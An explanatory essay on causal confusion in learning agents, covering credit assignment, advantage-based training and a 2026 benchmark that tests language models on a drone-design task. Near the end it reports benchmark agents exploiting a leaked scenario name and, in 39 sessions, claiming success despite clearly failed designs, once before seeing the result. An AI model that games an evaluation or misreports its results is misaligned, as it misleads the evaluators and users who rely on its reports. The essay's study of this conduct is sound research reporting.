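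The measure looks only one step ahead, so in the warning-sound game we have to count the final loss as part of the next step. If the alarm is sounding and the agent is equally likely to wait or mute, its influence over the sound is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and its influence over the loss is 0. These values match the agent's mistake, since muting changes the sound but not the loss. But if the shield is added as a third, equally likely option, the agent's influence over the sound and over the loss are both 0.92 bits. The measure describes how much control the agent has, but doesn't separate useful actions from useless ones.

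The choice of object also matters. An agent that earned a bonus for influencing the sound would have one more reason to press mute. Seitzer and colleagues leave this choice to the designer and assume that the agent can observe the full state.

### Which action changed the outcome?

In a longer game, an agent may take dozens of actions between an alarm and the damage. Working out how much each action contributed to the damage is called credit assignment. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that the usual method gives credit for an outcome to every action that came before it. The credit given to irrelevant actions averages out eventually, but this can take a lot of play.

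Hindsight methods start from the outcome and ask how likely each action was, given how things turned out. Suppose that on hearing the alarm, the agent waits half the time, mutes 30% of the time and raises the shield 20% of the time. A simple version would work like this:

1. The agent records what it did after each alarm and whether it then took damage.
2. Looking only at alarms that ended in damage, it works out how often it had taken each action.
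3. It divides this share by how often it takes the action in general.
4. It multiplies the result by the average damage per alarm, which is 8 points here, and adds whatever the action itself costs.

| Action on hearing the alarm | Share of all alarms | Share of alarms that ended in damage | Ratio | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50% | 62.5% | 1.25 | 10 |
| Mute | 30% | 37.5% | 1.25 | 10 |
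| Raise the shield | 20% | 0% | 0 | 3 |

Muting and waiting have the same ratio, so pressing the button made no difference to the damage. This comparison would correct the muting agent if it works backward from the actual damage. If it instead treated the quiet screen as the outcome and gave that screen its average value, muting would again seem to lead to almost no damage.

In this small game, the method gives the same answer as averaging full returns, so any advantages would have to appear in larger games. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), which introduced a family of such algorithms, reports that in its experiments they dealt with some key problems of credit assignment. It leaves open how well they would work with large neural networks.

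*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related approach that tries to remove luck from the comparison by considering what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same. The agent uses what it learns later in the round to estimate how well it could have expected to do, then compares its actual result with that estimate. The aim is to reduce noise without adding bias.

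An agent that tests playing with the sound off could need far fewer rounds if a replay showed afterwards whether an enemy was on its way. Without the replay, it has only its losses to compare, and these vary a lot by chance because they are 10 points in a fifth of rounds and 0 in the rest. It would need nearly 200 rounds with muting and 200 without to find out whether muting halves the risk. With the replay, it can count only the rounds in which an enemy attacked. If muting halved the risk, the agent would have only a 3% chance of taking damage in all of the first five muted attacks, which take about 25 muted rounds to occur.

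The later information must not depend on the action. If the agent compared only the rounds that ended without damage, it would leave out the damage that the shield prevents. The shield would then look worse than waiting, because it loses 3 points and waiting loses none in those rounds.

### Getting a network to use the right feature

Even an agent that observes the relevant facts may learn to ignore them, as the maze agents did when they stopped using the signal at the start. *Breaking Habits* argues that a common piece of the training method can reduce this problem. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of the situation:

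A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Here s is the full state and Φ(s) is the part of it that the agent's network still uses. Programmers normally use the advantage because it makes training less noisy. *Breaking Habits* proves that it can also be written as

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − average Q of the alternatives)

where p is how often this state and action occur among all those that look the same to the network. As a combination becomes more common, its advantage shrinks, and rare combinations count for more.

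The corridor with the key and the door illustrates this effect. The table gives the figures for stepping toward the door from the last square when the network uses only the agent's location.

| How often the agent takes the best action | Has the key? | Value of the step | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 1 | 0.305 |
| 50% | No | 0 | −0.695 |
| 90% | Yes | 1 | 0.006 |
| 90% | No | 0 | −0.994 |

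By the time the agent plays well, it almost always has the key when it reaches the square. Training on plain values keeps reinforcing the move right at full strength, so the network learns to move right at that square and stops taking the key into account. Training on advantages changes the network very little when the agent arrives with the key, and strongly in the rare case when it arrives without it.

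In all three test environments, agents trained on advantages also did well when something forced them off their usual route, while agents trained on plain values did poorly. PPO uses advantages too, but it failed in the earlier experiments. *Breaking Habits* argues that this is because most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of data, which removes the effect. In the key-and-door test, agents failed with rescaling and succeeded without it. Larger batches also helped agents trained on plain values in two of the three environments. *Breaking Habits* does not guarantee that the resulting features will be causal.

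Using the advantage could help the muting agent, but only if the agent also uses full returns. Suppose it mutes 90% of alarms and shields against the other 10%. With full returns, muting has an advantage of −0.7 and shielding +6.3, so training strongly reinforces the rare good action. If the agent bootstraps from the quiet screen instead, muting has an advantage of +0.1 and shielding −1.0. *Breaking Habits* acknowledges this limit, noting that its theorem no longer holds in the same form if the network estimates Q from the same incomplete features.

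Some recent work has a program write out the causal structure. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) asks language models to reconstruct the rules of nine simple games from records of play, and has them draft a causal graph before they write the rules as code. A person can check a graph more easily than a table of values. But if nobody mutes the alarm in the records, they still can't show which graph is right. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta-Causal World* (2025) has the agent intervene to discover the causal links, and allows for links that change with hidden conditions.

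### Learning how to experiment

An agent could learn the value of experiments once, from many games, instead of having to discover it in every new one. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) trained a network with memory on many small problems, each with its own causal structure. They used ordinary model-free learning and gave the network no rules for causal inference. It learned to choose informative interventions and draw causal conclusions in problems it had not been trained on.

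Reward alone can teach an agent which cues are causes, as a version of the warning-sound game shows. Suppose the agent plays many games, each with several rounds. The noise attracts the enemy in only half of the games, and the agent isn't told which. Always using the shield loses 3 points per alarm. Muting the first alarm as a test loses 5 points on average, but afterwards the agent can mute in the games where the noise attracts the enemy and shield in the others, which loses an average of 1.5 points per alarm. Testing is therefore the better policy in any game with at least three alarms. The agent would still need to remember the test result from one round to the next.

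An agent may not need to run experiments itself during training to learn how to find causes. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate experts who first experimented and then used what they had found. When these agents could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could also learn the strategy from a few worked examples with explanations.

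So passive training can teach an agent how to find out which cues are causes, even if it can't supply the answer for a new game. But this works only if the experts in the recordings didn't already know whether the noise attracted the enemy. If they knew, they would have no reason to test the button, and an imitator would never see a test.

Either kind of training could stop the agent from muting alarms out of habit, because an agent that had played some games where muting helps and some where it doesn't would use its first mute in a new game as a test and check whether the loss shrank. If it had only played games where muting helps, it would keep muting alarms in the new game, where doing so doesn't help.

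### Do language models avoid the mistake?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about causes, including many warnings that correlation is not causation. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether 30 models apply this when designing drones. Each model divides armor among seven parts, such as the engine, the wings and the antenna, to get as many drones as possible through a dangerous mission. It can usually consult past flight records, and it can test designs on up to 200 drones in at most ten batches. It then submits a final design, which flies 1,000 missions, and a report explaining why the design should work.

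In the "antenna trap", a working antenna sends out signals that help the enemy find the drone, but the records, which include only drones that survived, make it look as though a better-protected antenna keeps a drone safe. The best design leaves the antenna unarmored, so that a storm destroys it early in most missions and the drone becomes hard to detect. Chen and colleagues calculate that this design should save about 82% of drones, and they count 75% as a win.

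This differs from the warning-sound example because the antenna does affect survival, but in the opposite direction from what the records suggest. The "deployment zone trap" is a closer match. A hidden mission zone determines both a drone's altitude and its level of electromagnetic interference, and only the interference brings drones down. Because low-flying drones are lost more often, the records suggest buying better engines to fly higher, but this would not prevent losses, just as muting a warning sound does not remove the danger. The best design uses a shield and a signal filter against the interference, and should save about 80% of the drones.

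The table gives average survival for some of the models, from three attempts at each scenario. The last column covers all 14 scenarios, most of which are variations on the two traps.

| Model | Antenna trap | Deployment zone trap | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.2% | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning effort) | 69.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% |
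| Qwen3.7 Max | 66.8% | 73.6% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 57.5% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.0% | 70.3% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4% | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.0% | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 30 models | 67.2% | 60.4% | 62.1% |

The weakest models did about as well as chance. Random designs saved 52% of drones, and submitting the starting design unchanged saved 49%. Eight of the 30 models averaged more than 75% survival on the basic antenna trap, but none did on the basic deployment zone trap. Removing the bias from the records raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%, which suggests that misleading records caused much of the difficulty.

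Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the models shows reliable causal thinking. The survival figures alone are weaker evidence for this than they look. In two scenarios, conditions change between the tests and the final missions, and every model averaged below 35% survival. Excluding these scenarios raises Claude Opus 4.5's average from 68.0% to 74.4%. The calculated optimum isn't a firm upper limit either, since a winning run on the antenna trap, shown on their website, saved 926 of 1,000 drones.

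Chance also makes the task hard. If a model splits its 200 drones evenly into ten batches, each design gets only 20. The measured difference between two such batches is typically off by about 13 percentage points, more than the true 12-point difference between a design that saves 70% and one that saves 82%. Testing two designs on 100 drones each would reduce this error to about 6 points.

The models' designs and reports are more informative. In 74% of the 504 sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent tried at most two values for at least one component. In about one session in ten, the agent tested an antenna armor of 5 or less, which is close to the best design, but then submitted 10 or more. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 did this after 70% of its drones had survived a test at 5.

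Three other AI models graded the reports. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning, though the graders agreed only moderately on this part. Still, among agents whose test designs had saved 75–85% of drones, those graded as understanding the mechanism did 3 points better in the final missions, while the others did 4.5 points worse, presumably because they had mistaken a lucky batch for a good design.

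Some agents looked for the answer in the scenario's name, which the game's interface had accidentally exposed. Agents that used the name saved an average of 18.5 percentage points more drones. Chen and colleagues fixed this leak before collecting their main results. In 39 sessions, the agent claimed success although its design had clearly failed, and in at least one case it did so before seeing the result.

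The 30 models date from mid-2026 or earlier. Stronger ones have come out since, so these scores aren't an upper limit on what language models can do.

### Is a larger model enough?

Those who doubt that scale will fix causal confusion point out that language models train mostly by predicting a fixed collection of data. Suppose a program learns to predict damage from recordings of two groups of players who never use the shield. One group leaves the alarm connected and the other disconnects it. If both groups play equally many rounds, damage follows a quiet screen 11% of the time overall. But the risk is 0% in the first group and 20% in the second, so a prediction of 11% is wrong for both, and a thousand times as many recordings would not change it.

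The reply is that a capable program can work out which group it is watching. After ten quiet rounds in a row, there is a 90% chance that somebody has disconnected the alarm, and the estimated risk of an attack rises to 18%. A larger model can notice more such clues. The recordings even contain an experiment, because the second group is still attacked when there is no noise. Text is full of such secondhand experiments, with explanations of what they showed, and people also learn most of their science by reading.

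Doubters can accept all this and still question whether a model that knows about causes will use that knowledge when it acts. In CausalGame, more reasoning didn't reliably raise scores. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% with its default reasoning effort, 67.8% with high effort and 65.4% with the highest. Scores were also only weakly related to performance on most other benchmarks.

Newer models did better in several families, but not in all. The average rose from 57.3% for GPT-5.2 to 66.8% for GPT-5.5, from 58.2% for GLM-4.7 to 67.8% for GLM-5.2, and from 58.2% for Kimi K2.5 to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6. It fell from 68.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 64.5% for MiniMax M2 to 57.6% for MiniMax M2.7. Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence about scale.

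Further training through action is the most promising answer to the doubters, since it lets a model learn from the effects of its own interventions, but it isn't guaranteed to work. A model that trains in one game may learn only which cues work there, as the agents in the mazes did. The training would have to include games in which the same cue plays different roles, and reward the model for identifying which cues are causes in each.

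A model of any size can only guess what a button does if its data never show anyone pressing it. Its guess will often be good, because it has learned from text that alarms don't normally cause the dangers they warn of. But background knowledge can also mislead. For example, protecting the antenna makes sense in most machines, but a particular machine may be an exception.
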